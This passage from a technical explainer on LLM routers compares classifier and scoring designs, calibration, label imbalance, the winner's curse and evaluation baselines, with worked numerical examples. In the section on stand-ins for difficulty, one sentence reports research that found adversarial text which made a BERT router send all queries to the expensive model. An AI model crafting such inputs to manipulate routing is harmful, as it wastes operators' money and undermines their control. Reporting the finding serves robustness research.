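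An operator can't undo the difference by resetting the threshold, because the treatment of ties also changes the order of the queries.

| Query | Strong wins | Tie | Weak wins | Ties left out | Ties count half | Ties count as strong wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

If the budget allows only one call to the strong model, that call goes to B when ties are left out and to A otherwise. Leaving ties out suits an operator who wants to save money, since a tie means the cheaper model would have been good enough. But it ignores the 0.4 chance that the weak model would answer B better. Counting ties as half ranks queries by P(strong wins) − P(weak wins). This ranking is better for quality if wins and losses are equally large.

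A tie also doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. Not Diamond's *RoRF* describes a router built from random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. It uses separate labels for "both right" and "both wrong". Neither outcome justifies paying for the strong model, but a high probability that both will be wrong could still be useful, for instance as a reason to pass the query to a person.

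### Choosing among many models

With more than two models, a classifier can have one output per model. The usual label is the cheapest model that answers the query correctly. If Mistral-7B fails on a question and both Mixtral and GPT-4 get it right, the label is Mixtral. The softmax and the loss work as before, and the router picks the model with the largest output. Other classifiers can learn from the same labels. ULab UIUC's *Router families* lists a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin.

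These labels are a poor guide to how good the models are. In *LLMRank*, Agrawal and Gupta (2025) counted them for 34,623 RouterBench prompts and 11 models, after dropping prompts that no model solved. Mistral-7B, the smallest model, was the label for 28.9% of prompts, and GPT-4 for 2.0%. Yet on the test prompts, GPT-4 had an average quality of 0.812 and Mistral-7B had 0.571. Mistral-7B cost about a twenty-fourth as much as GPT-4.

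Cross-entropy treats every wrong label alike. If the router picks GPT-4 when the label is Mistral-7B, the user usually still gets a right answer and the operator overpays, but if it picks Mistral-7B when the label is GPT-4, the answer is wrong. An operator should therefore judge such a router primarily by the quality and cost of the answers it leads to, and secondarily by its accuracy on the labels.

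### A likely gain can be a small one

A router with two models has the same limitation, because the probability that the strong model wins doesn't measure by how much it wins. For example, suppose the answers to two queries are graded out of ten, and the models tie whenever the strong one doesn't win.

| Query | Chance that the strong model wins | Gain when it wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
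| A: reword a polite email | 0.60 | 0.2 points | 0.12 |
| B: find the bug in a payroll program | 0.30 | 5 points | 1.50 |

At α = 0.5, the router sends the email to the strong model and the payroll bug to the weak one. Lowering α to 0.3 sends both to the strong model, and no value of α sends only the payroll bug there. Better training wouldn't help, since both probabilities in the example are exactly right.

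One remedy is to add a margin to the labels. Hybrid LLM, an early router that Ding and colleagues published in 2024, counts the weak model as good enough if its answer scores no more than a set amount below the strong model's. With a margin of one point, the small gains on A no longer count, so its chance of needing the strong model drops to zero while B's stays at 0.30. But the labels still ignore how far a gain exceeds the margin. A third query with a 40% chance of a two-point gain would rank above B, although its expected gain is only 0.8 points.

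The evidence for Hybrid LLM is also narrow. Ong and colleagues point out that its labels came from BARTScore, an automatic text score, and that its tests used held-out queries from the same dataset as its training data. Good results on those tests are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar queries.

Soft labels keep more of the information. Agrawal and Gupta first compute a utility for every model on every prompt, as in the kNN rule, then divide the utilities by 0.5 and apply the softmax to get a target for each model. Utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give targets of 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10, where an ordinary label would give 1, 0 and 0. Training therefore penalises confusion between the first two models only slightly. Their network also learns to predict the utilities, so it is as much a scoring-based router as a classifier.

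When set to ignore cost, LLMRank reached a quality of 0.843 on RouterBench for a third of what GPT-4 cost. Two earlier routers scored 0.816 and 0.815. It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the labels, because Agrawal and Gupta took those two figures from another paper, whose test data may differ, and because LLMRank uses inputs that the other routers lack.

Engineers at Anyscale, where some of the RouteLLM researchers worked, also decided against labels that only named the model to use. Anyscale's tutorial *Building an LLM Router for High Quality and Cost Effective Responses* explains that they found the signal too weak and switched to grades from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues describe the same scale in the causal-LLM router. Because the Anyscale source is a tutorial, it is better evidence of what practitioners found workable than of how much the grades help.

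### Calibration

Multiplying a predicted win rate by the size of a gain makes sense only if the classifier is calibrated. This means, for example, that the strong model wins on about 60% of the queries to which the classifier gives a win rate of 0.6.

The scores and median win rates that Zhang and colleagues report allow a rough check of the routers' calibration. GPT-4o could beat Mixtral outright only where Mixtral was wrong, which puts its true share of wins between 13% and 40% on their 100 MMLU questions and between 44% and 58% on the GSM8K maths problems. A calibrated router should therefore predict clearly higher win rates on GSM8K, but the BERT router's median was slightly lower there. The other three routers had plausible medians on MMLU, but their GSM8K medians look too low, with none above 0.34. The check is imprecise because medians aren't averages and a voter may prefer one of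 two correct answers. Still, it suggests that none of the four routers gives probabilities an operator could trust on both benchmarks.

Temperature scaling is the simplest fix. The operator divides every logit by the number T that gives the lowest loss on held-back queries with known outcomes. A T of 2 turns the probabilities [0.4, 0.4, 0.2] into the less confident [0.37, 0.37, 0.26]. In a classifier with two labels, this never changes the order of the queries, so a router with a fixed budget makes the same choices as before. Scaling is useful when the operator wants to derive α from prices or weigh win rates by the size of the gain. It corrects only general over- or underconfidence, so a router that ranks the MMLU questions above the maths problems will still do so afterwards.

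There is clearer evidence for setting the threshold on the traffic the router will handle. Shafran and colleagues wanted to send half the queries to the strong model, but a threshold set on Chatbot Arena queries sent it about 98% of MMLU and GSM8K queries. When they set a new threshold for each benchmark using 1,000 of its queries, the BERT router sent the strong model 47% of the MMLU test questions and 56% of the GSM8K ones. This method needs only an unlabeled sample of the traffic, but it controls spending without making the predicted win rates more accurate.

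A router can also send a query to a default model when the classifier's confidence is low. NVIDIA's *LLM Classifier Routing* does this, and its built-in policies for two models use the strong model as the default. This protects quality on low-confidence queries, but it also depends on calibration, because an overconfident classifier will seldom trigger the fallback.

### Rare labels and noisy votes

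If GPT-4 is the right label for only 2% of prompts, a classifier can keep its loss fairly low by giving GPT-4 a probability near 0.02 every time, but the router will then almost never pick GPT-4. Class weights, the usual remedy, multiply the loss on rare labels. With two labels and a weight of nine on the rare one, a true probability of 0.1 for the rare label comes out as 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. The router picks the rare label more often, but its output no longer estimates the true probability and needs correcting before anyone uses it that way.

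Class weights may make very little difference in a two-model router with a fixed budget, because an ideal classifier would rank queries in the same order with or without them. They matter more when a classifier chooses among many models by picking the largest output. Published evidence on their use in routers seems scarce.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) provides better evidence of the problem itself. It compared ten routing methods under the same conditions and attributed most of their shortfall against the oracle to "model-recall failures". The term suggests that routers often miss the few models able to answer a query. This would be expected if they had learned to favour common labels, though other causes are possible. Many of the methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

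The imbalance favours small models when the labels name the cheapest correct model, and strong models when the labels come from preference data. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested a router with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of five models. It sent most queries to GPT-4o, the most capable of the five, which they attribute to training data dominated by high-performing models. They call the experiment preliminary.

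Random noise in the votes does less harm than bias. Suppose a fifth of voters pick the wrong model by accident. A true win rate of 0.9 then appears as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and one of 0.1 appears as 0.26. The win rates move towards 0.5 but stay in order, so more votes can make up for the noise. More votes don't fix bias. If voters like long answers and the strong model writes longer ones, it wins votes even on questions that both models got right, and further votes of the same kind repeat the error.

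Ong and colleagues' results show that this design depends heavily on its training records. Trained on Arena votes alone, the BERT router had to send 78% of MT-Bench queries to GPT-4 to recover half of GPT-4's lead over Mixtral, while random routing needed only 49%. With 120,000 verdicts from the GPT-4 judge added, the router needed 20%. They attribute the poor first result to training a large network on too little data. The added records may also have helped because they compared exactly the two models in the test, and because a judging model also grades MT-Bench, so the router may partly have learned which answers such judges rate highly. On GSM8K, which has an answer key, the same addition produced a much smaller improvement, from 59% to 45%, with random routing at 50%.

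### Adding a model

A classifier with 11 outputs cannot choose a twelfth model. To include one, the operator has to add an output, run the new model on past queries and retrain the classifier. The problem is worse when each label names the cheapest correct model, because a cheap new model makes the old label wrong on every query it answers correctly. A price cut can also change the labels, even if every model's answers stay the same.

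The labels "strong" and "weak" are more durable because they name roles. Ong and colleagues took the BERT router trained on Arena votes and GPT-4 verdicts and used it, without retraining, to choose between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and between a large and a small Llama 3.1. On MT-Bench, averaged over a range of budgets, it recovered 68% and 67% of the strong model's lead, compared with 75% for the original pair and about half for random routing. The router transfers fairly well, at least to pairs in which one model is better at all kinds of task. It would probably fail if one model were better at code and the other at law, since neither would fit the role of the strong model.

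### Stand-ins for difficulty

A classifier can lower its training loss by using any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not that feature reflects difficulty, and a query's topic is easier to detect than its difficulty. Suppose the strong model won 80% of the training contests about code, mostly on long debugging tasks. Giving every query that contains code a score of 0.8 would lower the loss on those records, but it would also send a question about how to sort three numbers to the more expensive strong model. The released BERT router behaves much like this. In tests by Kassem and colleagues, it sent 98% to 100% of simple maths and coding questions to the strong model. Attackers can also exploit such features. Shafran and colleagues found text that, when added to queries the BERT router would have sent to the weak model, made it send all of them to the strong model instead.

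The obvious remedy is to add easy coding questions on which the two models tied, so that the topic alone no longer predicts the label. Kassem and colleagues leave the choice of fix to later work. Agrawal and Gupta instead give their network explicit descriptions of each prompt, including its difficulty, the reasoning it needs, the form of the answer and the type of task. The network can therefore still rely on the type of task. On MBPP, a coding benchmark that supplied only 370 of the prompts, LLMRank's quality-first version scored 0.744, below GPT-4's 0.792 on its own.

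## Scoring-based routers: predicting how well a model will answer

A scoring-based router predicts a separate score, s(M, q), for how well each model M will answer a query q. In principle, it can distinguish an email on which the strong model would score 0.2 points higher from a payroll bug on which it would score 5 points higher. The router subtracts λ times the price of the call from each model's score and picks the model with the highest result. A kNN router chooses the same way, but a scoring-based router computes s from parameters learned in training instead of averaging stored results.

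Suppose a router has three models to choose from and predicts the scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Predicted score | Cost in cents | Result at λ = 0.005 | Result at λ = 0.02 | Result at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.92 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.80 | −1.48 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

As λ rises, the router switches from the strong model to the middle one and then to the weak one. The operator can change λ at any time without retraining. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes most routers as a predictor that scores the models and a selector that picks the one with the highest score.

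The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) objects that a single blended score treats an unnecessary expense and a wrong answer as interchangeable. At λ = 0.02, wasting five cents lowers the score as much as losing a tenth of the quality scale. If wrong answers are dangerous, an operator could first rule out every model whose predicted quality is below a minimum, then apply the price penalty only to the rest.

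### Matrix factorisation

The MF router adapts matrix factorisation, a method used in recommendation systems. A film website's ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and most cells are empty. Matrix factorisation learns a short list of numbers for each user and each film, then combines the two lists to predict a missing rating. Ong and colleagues replace users with queries and films with language models. Their data records which of two models won on a query instead of a rating for each model, so the router has to learn scores that would explain those results.

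The score of model M on query q is

δ(M, q) = w₂ᵀ(v_M ⊙ (W₁ᵀv_q + b))

Here v_q is the query's embedding and v_M is a list of numbers that the router learns for the model. The matrix W₁ and the list b convert the embedding into a list as long as v_M. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and w₂ gives each of the products a weight before the router adds them up. The predicted win rate is

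P(strong wins | q) = σ(δ_strong − δ_weak), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the SW router, with strengths that depend on the query. It has no outcome for ties either.

In an example with two-entry lists, W₁ᵀ has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), b is (0.5, 0.2), and w₂ is (1, 2). The strong model's list is (0.8, 1.0) and the weak model's is (0.2, 0.9). A debugging question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and a request to reword an email has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8).

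| Step | Debugging question | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Converted query, W₁ᵀv_q + b | (2.5, 1.0) | (0.1, 1.0) |
| Strong model's score | 1 × 2.0 + 2 × 1.0 = 4.00 | 1 × 0.08 + 2 × 1.0 = 2.08 |
| Weak model's score | 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.30 | 1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.82 |
| Difference | 1.70 | 0.26 |
| Predicted win rate | 0.85 | 0.56 |

With α = 0.7, the debugging question goes to the strong model and the email to the weak one.

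For a fixed pair of models, the difference between the scores in this example is always 1.2x + 0.8y + 0.34, where x and y are the two entries of the embedding. The router is then a logistic regression with one weight for each entry and a constant, which helps explain why it is fast and needs little data. Ong and colleagues trained it on a GPU with 8 GB of memory. With Arena votes alone, it needed about a third as many calls to the strong model as the BERT router did to recover half of GPT-4's lead on MT-Bench.

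The simplicity also limits what the router can learn. The strong model has little advantage on very easy queries, which both models get right, or on impossible ones, which both get wrong. Its advantage is greatest on queries of intermediate difficulty. But the win rate that the MF router predicts for the strong model can only rise or only fall along any one direction in embedding space. If difficulty were one of those directions, the router would have to send impossible queries to the strong model along with the moderately hard ones.

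Because the scores come from votes, a large difference between two values of δ means that one model is likely to win, not that it would win by a large margin. The router therefore has the same difficulty as a classifier in handling small but likely gains.

Adding a model to a scoring-based router takes less training than adding one to a classifier. An operator could keep W₁, b and w₂ fixed and fit only a new list v_M, using contests between the new model and models the router already covers.

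### A language model that grades the weak model

The causal-LLM router uses Llama-3-8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base. A causal LLM generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Ong and colleagues put the query in a prompt, added their labels to the model's vocabulary and used the probabilities of those labels, so the router never has to write an answer. It accepts up to 2,048 tokens, four times as many as the BERT router. Training it took eight large GPUs, compared with one small GPU for MF.

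In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the labels are grades from 1 to 5 for the weak model's answer. The predicted win rate is one minus the probability that the grade is 4 or 5.

| Query | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Chance of 4 or 5 | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
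| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With α = 0.5, C goes to the strong model, while A and B go to the weak one. A and B have the same win rate, although the weak model is six times as likely to get the lowest grade on B as on A. The cut-off at 4 reduces five grades to a yes or a no. Moving it to 3 would separate the two queries, with win rates of 0.15 for A and 0.35 for B. An operator could also rank queries by the average grade, which is 3.70 for A and 3.25 for B.

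This calculation uses no information about the strong model. The router's "win rate" is the chance that the weak model's answer will fall short, whether or not the strong model's would be any better. If someone asks about an event that neither model has any information on, the router should predict a low grade and choose the strong model, so the operator pays for an answer that will fail too. However, the operator can replace the strong model without retraining the router, while replacing the weak model makes the grades obsolete.

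Under this definition, the router looks even less calibrated than in the earlier check. Mixtral failed on 86 of the 100 GSM8K problems, so a typical win rate should be around 0.86, far above the router's median of 0.34. The grades may come from a judge more lenient than an answer key, which would explain some of the difference.

### Learning from a reward model

A router can also learn from a reward model's ratings of answers. In *Routing to the Expert*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran all the candidate models on training queries, rated the answers with a reward model, and trained a small router, Zooter, to predict the ratings from the query alone. Zooter can therefore choose a model for a new query without running all the candidates. The six candidates were all 13-billion-parameter models based on Llama, including WizardLM, Llama-2-Chat and specialists in code and maths. They cost about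 the same to run, so the aim was to improve answers rather than cut costs.

Training took four steps:

1. All six models answered about 48,000 queries from a varied collection.
2. A reward model, QwenRM, rated every answer.
3. For each query, the softmax function turned the six ratings into shares that add up to 1.
4. A router with 86 million parameters learned to reproduce those shares from the query.

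Ratings of 2, 1 and 0 for three models would become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and ratings of −3, −4 and −5 would become the same shares, because the softmax depends only on the differences between ratings. Zooter's output therefore doesn't show whether the best model will be good or only less bad than the others. In this respect Zooter resembles the soft-label classifiers described earlier, although the survey *Doing More with Less* (2025) calls it a regression model. Tryage, an earlier router that the survey also describes, keeps the absolute level by using a small BERT model to predict each candidate's loss (a measure of error) on the query.

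Individual ratings are noisy, so Lu, Yuan and colleagues blended each one with the model's average rating on queries with the same topic tags. The best mixture gave the individual rating a weight of 0.3 and the average 0.7. If a model's answer got a rating of 4 and its average for the tag was 2, the router would learn from 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6. Averages alone worked better than individual ratings alone, apparently because most of the useful information was about which model suits which kind of query, which is also what a cluster router relies on.

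The bias that Ong and colleagues object to in Zooter's training can come from the reward model. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer ones and the reward model adds half a point for length. The wordier model's share becomes 0.62 and the other's 0.38, instead of 0.5 each. The router doesn't take the answers as input, so it learns to prefer the wordier model. Smoothing doesn't help, because every average includes the half point.

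*Routing to the Expert* reports measurements that show an inherited weakness, this one in judging correctness rather than length. The table gives the average score on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of programming problems), where answers are checked objectively.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Zooter | 34.2 |
| QwenRM, choosing after it has read all six answers | 38.6 |
| UltraRM, the best of five reward models, choosing in the same way | 40.1 |
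| WizardLM for every query | 44.2 |
| Oracle | 75.3 |

Choosing answers by QwenRM's ratings gave worse results than always using WizardLM, even though QwenRM had access to all the answers. A router that learns from those ratings has little chance of doing better. Lu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that reward models still had trouble judging knowledge, maths and code. *Doing More with Less* attributes the result more to the candidates, all of which did poorly on these tests. Weak candidates can't be the whole explanation, since picking the right one each time would have scored 75.3.

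Zooter did better on the tests that GPT-4 graded than on those with objective answers. Across all 26 tests, it came first on 44%, compared with 31% for Llama-2-Chat, which Lu, Yuan and colleagues treat as the best single model. However, WizardLM used alone had a slightly better average rank than Zooter (1.83 against 1.94, where lower is better). Zooter may have done better on the GPT-4-graded tests partly because QwenRM and GPT-4 rate similar kinds of answers highly, but the tests with objective answers also cover different subjects, which could explain some of the gap.

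Zooter's training method seems sound when the ratings it learns from are reliable. Zooter was among the most accurate methods that Lu, Zhang and colleagues compared on benchmarks that record whether each answer was correct.

### Predicting accuracy and cost

CARROT, by Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), makes two predictions for each model, the probability of a correct answer and the cost of the call in dollars. It then computes a risk,

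μ × (predicted error rate) + (1 − μ) × (predicted cost)

and picks the model with the lowest. The weight μ does the same job as λ. Because the predictions don't depend on μ, the operator can train the router once and then trace the whole curve of quality against cost.

Predicting the cost is useful because list prices are per token and models differ in how many tokens they produce. A 3,000-token answer from a model priced at $2 per million output tokens costs 0.6 cents, while an 800-token answer from one priced at $5 costs 0.4 cents, so the model with the higher list price is cheaper to use. Somerstep and colleagues predict the number of input and output tokens on their own dataset, SPROUT, and multiply these by current prices, so a price change requires no retraining.

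SPROUT contains about 45,000 prompts with answers from 13 models, and another model, Llama-3.1-70B, checks each answer against a reference. The team built two versions of CARROT. One fine-tunes RoBERTa, with shared parameters and a separate final layer for each model. The other averages over nearest neighbours, which makes it similarity-based by the definition used here. CARROT mainly adds the pair of predictions, and any method that estimates them can be used.

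Somerstep and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no method can learn to route at a faster rate than this one in the worst case. In the simplest form of the result, with one quantity to predict, the extra risk compared with an ideal router shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 + a)γ / (2γ + d))

where n is the number of records, d is the dimension of the space of queries, γ measures how smoothly accuracy varies between similar queries, and a is larger when near-ties between models are rarer. The best possible rate can still be very slow. With d = 10, γ = 1 and a = 0, halving the extra risk takes 4,096 times as many records. With a = 1 it takes 64 times as many. The theorem shows that CARROT wastes little of its data, not that a realistic amount of data is enough.

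In the CARROT paper's tests, the router came close to GPT-4's accuracy on RouterBench at half the cost, and clearly beat two-model routers, including MF. The paper attributes its lead over those routers to having all the models to choose from, so the result is weak evidence about whether scoring is better than classifying.

### Item-response models

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It describes each person by an ability and each question by a difficulty, and estimates both from a table of who answered what correctly. *IRT-Router* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models, with 20 of them as the test-takers and queries from 12 datasets as the questions. In the standard textbook version, the probability of a correct answer is

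P(correct) = σ(k(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the query's difficulty and k controls how sharply the query separates strong models from weak ones. To route a new query, the router has to predict β and k from its text.

Suppose the strong model has an ability of 2, the weak one has 0.5, and k is 1.5.

| Difficulty of the query | Strong model | Weak model | Gain from the strong model |
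|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (easy) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 1 (moderate) | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 3 (very hard) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The gain rises and then falls, the pattern the MF router can't represent. With a price penalty of 0.3, only the moderate query goes to the strong model. The abilities and difficulties are also easy to interpret, which Song, Huang and colleagues consider one of the design's main attractions.

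The weakness is that, with a single ability score per model, the router predicts higher accuracy for the stronger model on every query, even in fields where the weaker model is a specialist. Giving each model a separate score for each skill avoids this but requires more records. *IRT-Router* reports better results than rival methods, but its method was one of the least accurate in the comparison by Lu, Zhang and colleagues.

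### Scores on different scales

A rule that compares the scores of different models works only if those scores were measured in the same way. Suppose an operator adds a new model to a router and grades its answers with a newer judging model, which gives half a point more for answers of the same quality. If the old and new models cost the same, the router will choose the new one even for queries on which the old one is better by less than half a point. Testing models on different queries causes the same problem. A model tested mostly on easy questions may score 85%, while a better one tested mostly on hard questions scores 75%.

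The safest approach is to have every model answer the same queries and have the same judge grade all the answers. If the judge has to change, the operator can regrade a sample of old answers and correct for the average difference. MF avoids the problem because each vote compares two models on the same query. But its scores are only relative. Adding 3 to both models' scores doesn't change the comparison between them, so an operator can't use the scores to set a minimum acceptable quality.

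### Overestimating the winner

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the error when choosing among proposed changes to a model, and the same mathematics applies to choosing among models.

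Suppose ten models are equally good on a query, and the router's score for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winner's score is on average about 7.7 points too high. The overestimate is 2.8 points with two models and 9.3 with 20. It doesn't make the answers worse when the models are equally good, but it misleads an operator who uses the winning scores to forecast quality, so any forecast should come from fresh queries.

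Users can get worse answers when some models' scores are noisier than others. Suppose nine models have a true score of 80 and errors of 2 points, while a newcomer, tested on only about 20 similar queries, has a true score of 75 and an error of 10 points. The newcomer will have the highest estimated score on roughly one kind of query in five, and users will get worse answers to those queries. If its error were also 2 points, it would almost never have the highest score.

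The usual remedy is to move each score towards the average, and to move noisy scores further. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates a candidate's expected true lead over the average by multiplying its measured lead by h², the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences. If models' true scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 4, an established model with a standard error of 2 points has an h² of 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.80, so its measured score of 83 becomes 82.4. A newcomer with a standard error of 10 points has an h² of 16 / (16 + 100) = 0.14, so its measured score of 88 becomes 81.1, and the router picks the established model.

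### Drift towards the strongest model

Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, found that many routers given a larger budget send almost every query to the most expensive model, rather than only the queries that need a better one. In their tests, a budget is a maximum price per query, and the router picks the model with the highest score within that price. On RouterBench, with 11 models, several routers sent nearly 100% of queries to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it. An oracle that chose the cheapest of the equally good models used GPT-4 for less than 20%.

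On about 95% of RouterBench queries, at least two models with different prices did equally well, so routers often have the chance to overpay. They overpay if they consistently prefer the more expensive model in such cases. To find where this preference comes from, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into its average over all queries and the part that varies with the query. They then measured how often routers of different kinds scored the more expensive model higher when the cheaper one was just as good.

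| Router | Full score | Average only | Query-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46–49% |
| kNN | 78.8% | 94.8% | 46–49% |
| Pairwise ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 46–49% |

An unbiased router would be at 50%. The preference comes almost entirely from the averages. The routers have learned that GPT-4 is better in general, and they prefer it even where the choice makes no difference.

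For example, suppose the strong model is right on 80% of queries and the weak one on 70%, and the router's predicted score for each model on a query is only a fifth of the way from that model's average to its true result on that query.

| True results | Predicted score, strong | Predicted score, weak | Choice when price is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.84 | 0.76 | strong |
| Only the strong model right | 0.84 | 0.56 | strong |
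| Only the weak model right | 0.64 | 0.76 | weak |
| Both wrong | 0.64 | 0.56 | strong |

The router makes no mistakes about quality, but it pays for the strong model whenever the two models tie. When a query contains little usable information, regression shrinks each prediction towards the model's own average, so the averages decide the ties. The remedy for the winner's curse instead shrinks scores towards an average shared by all the models. Averaging over more neighbours has a similar effect to regression. Lai and colleagues found that the preference for the strong model grew steadily with k, the number of neighbours, so the larger neighbourhoods that gave Li better results overall may also lead to more overpayment.

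A model with more variable scores wins more often, so Lai and colleagues tested whether noise explained the preference. The preference hardly changed when they gave all the models equally variable scores. The routers also overpaid on the queries they had been trained on, so unfamiliar queries were not the cause. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, which cites an earlier version of this work, treats the drift as a failure specific to routers that predict a score for each model, but the result for pairwise ranking suggests that it is more widespread.

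Classifiers can instead come to favor whichever label is most common. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right label for 79.3% of training queries. The classifier wrongly sent 621 hard queries to that model and made the opposite error only once. It relied mostly on query length. Training with balanced labels made it use the larger models again, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%.

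In the four-row example, any price penalty between 0.08 and 0.28 would stop the overpayment and still send the second query to the strong model. Real predictions have errors, and this range narrows as the predictions get weaker. If the router could predict only a twentieth of the way to the true result, the penalty would have to be between 0.095 and 0.145. Lai and colleagues tried a regression with a cost penalty, and it did not match the strongest model's quality at any budget on any of their four benchmarks.

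EquiRouter learns from pairs of models to rank the better one higher, or the cheaper one if the two are about equally good. On RouterBench it matched GPT-4's quality for 89% of the cost of using GPT-4 throughout, compared with 98% for the best existing router. Very little of that saving came from the rule about ties. Removing the rule left the cost at 89% on RouterBench and raised it by between 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points on the other three benchmarks. Most of the improvement must have come from learning to rank the models and from a better representation of how each one suits a query.

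Relying on averages also makes routers less accurate on hard queries. Lu, Zhang and colleagues looked at queries that at most three of nine models answered correctly. The routers kept choosing the models that were strongest overall, while the correct answers were spread more evenly across the nine. These queries made up 14% of the test but accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

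## Testing the three designs on ordinary queries

A router can score well on a test without choosing models well. It may have sent nearly every query to the stronger model, or choosing randomly between the stronger and weaker models might have given the same quality at the same cost. A useful test has to rule out these explanations, and many published results leave at least one of them open.

### How to run a test

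1. Collect queries from the traffic that the router will handle, and set some aside before training. *LLMRouterBench*, for example, uses 70% of its queries for training and 30% for testing, and averages the results over five random splits.
2. Have every candidate model answer every query, and store the score and cost of each answer. Testing another router then only means looking up the answers it would have chosen.
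3. Choose k, the threshold and any other settings on a separate set of queries, so that the test queries play no part in tuning.
4. Run the router at several budgets and record what it actually spends at each.
5. Compare it with four yardsticks: the best single model, a random mix at the same price, plain kNN and the oracle.

The best single model is what an operator would use without a router. A random mix assigns queries to two models at random in fixed proportions, so its expected quality lies on the straight line between theirs. Comparison with plain kNN shows whether a more complicated router is worth using, since Li found kNN hard to beat. The oracle marks the upper limit.

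A random mix of two well-chosen models is a harder baseline to beat than random choice among all the candidates. With the 13 large models in *LLMRouterBench*, uniform random choice scored 53.5 and cost $52, while using only Qwen3-235B, a cheap open model, scored 55.7 and cost $7.

Another weakness of random splits is that they put questions from the same datasets into both training and testing, so a router can learn to recognise each dataset and pick the model that does best on it. Real traffic isn't grouped so neatly. An operator can check whether a router relies on these groups by leaving whole datasets or customers out of training and testing on them.

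### Measuring quality and cost together

For two models, the usual measure is the share of the strong model's lead that the router recovers:

share recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

If the strong model scores 80, the weak one 60 and the router 75, the router has recovered 75% of the strong model's lead over the weak one. Random routing recovers, on average, a percentage of the lead equal to the percentage of queries it sends to the strong model. Ong and colleagues report the percentage of queries that must go to the strong model to recover half the lead, which is about 50% for random routing. They also report the percentage of the lead recovered, averaged over all possible percentages of queries sent to the strong model.

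When a router chooses among more than two models, researchers often plot quality against cost and measure the area under the curve, or look for the Pareto frontier. A router is on the frontier if no other option is better on quality or cost without being worse on the other. *LLMRouterBench* also reports the largest gain over the best single model and the largest cost saving that preserves that model's accuracy.

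Averaging relative gains across datasets can show an improvement even when average accuracy falls. For example, if a router raises accuracy from 10% to 15% on a hard dataset and lowers it from 80% to 70% on an easy one, the relative changes are +50% and −12.5%. These average to a gain of almost 19%, but average accuracy has fallen from 45% to 42.5%.

None of these measures includes waiting time. On τ²-Bench, a set of tasks that require tools, two models in *LLMRouterBench* had similar accuracy and cost, but one took an estimated 32 seconds and the other 262.

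### The savings announced in 2024

In 2024 LMSYS announced that its routers could cut costs by more than 85% on MT-Bench, 45% on MMLU and 35% on GSM8K compared with using only GPT-4, while still reaching 95% of GPT-4's performance. Those figures did much to make routers popular, but part of the MT-Bench saving doesn't require a router. Mixtral was already so close to GPT-4 on MT-Bench that reaching 95% of GPT-4's score meant closing only about half of the gap between them. Sending a random 49% of queries to GPT-4 achieves that and saves about half the money, so the best router's own contribution was to raise the saving from about half to 85%. That is still a large gain, but it comes from open-ended questions graded by a judging model, and the gains were much smaller on MMLU and GSM8K, which have answer keys.

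### A coin toss on grade-school maths

The random-mix test is easy to apply to published results. On the 100 GSM8K problems that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-4o scored 58 and Mixtral 14, so choosing between them by coin toss should score about 36. The four RouteLLM routers scored between 33 and 38 when they were set to send half the queries to GPT-4o and were not under attack. An ideal router that also sent half the queries to GPT-4o would have scored at least 58.

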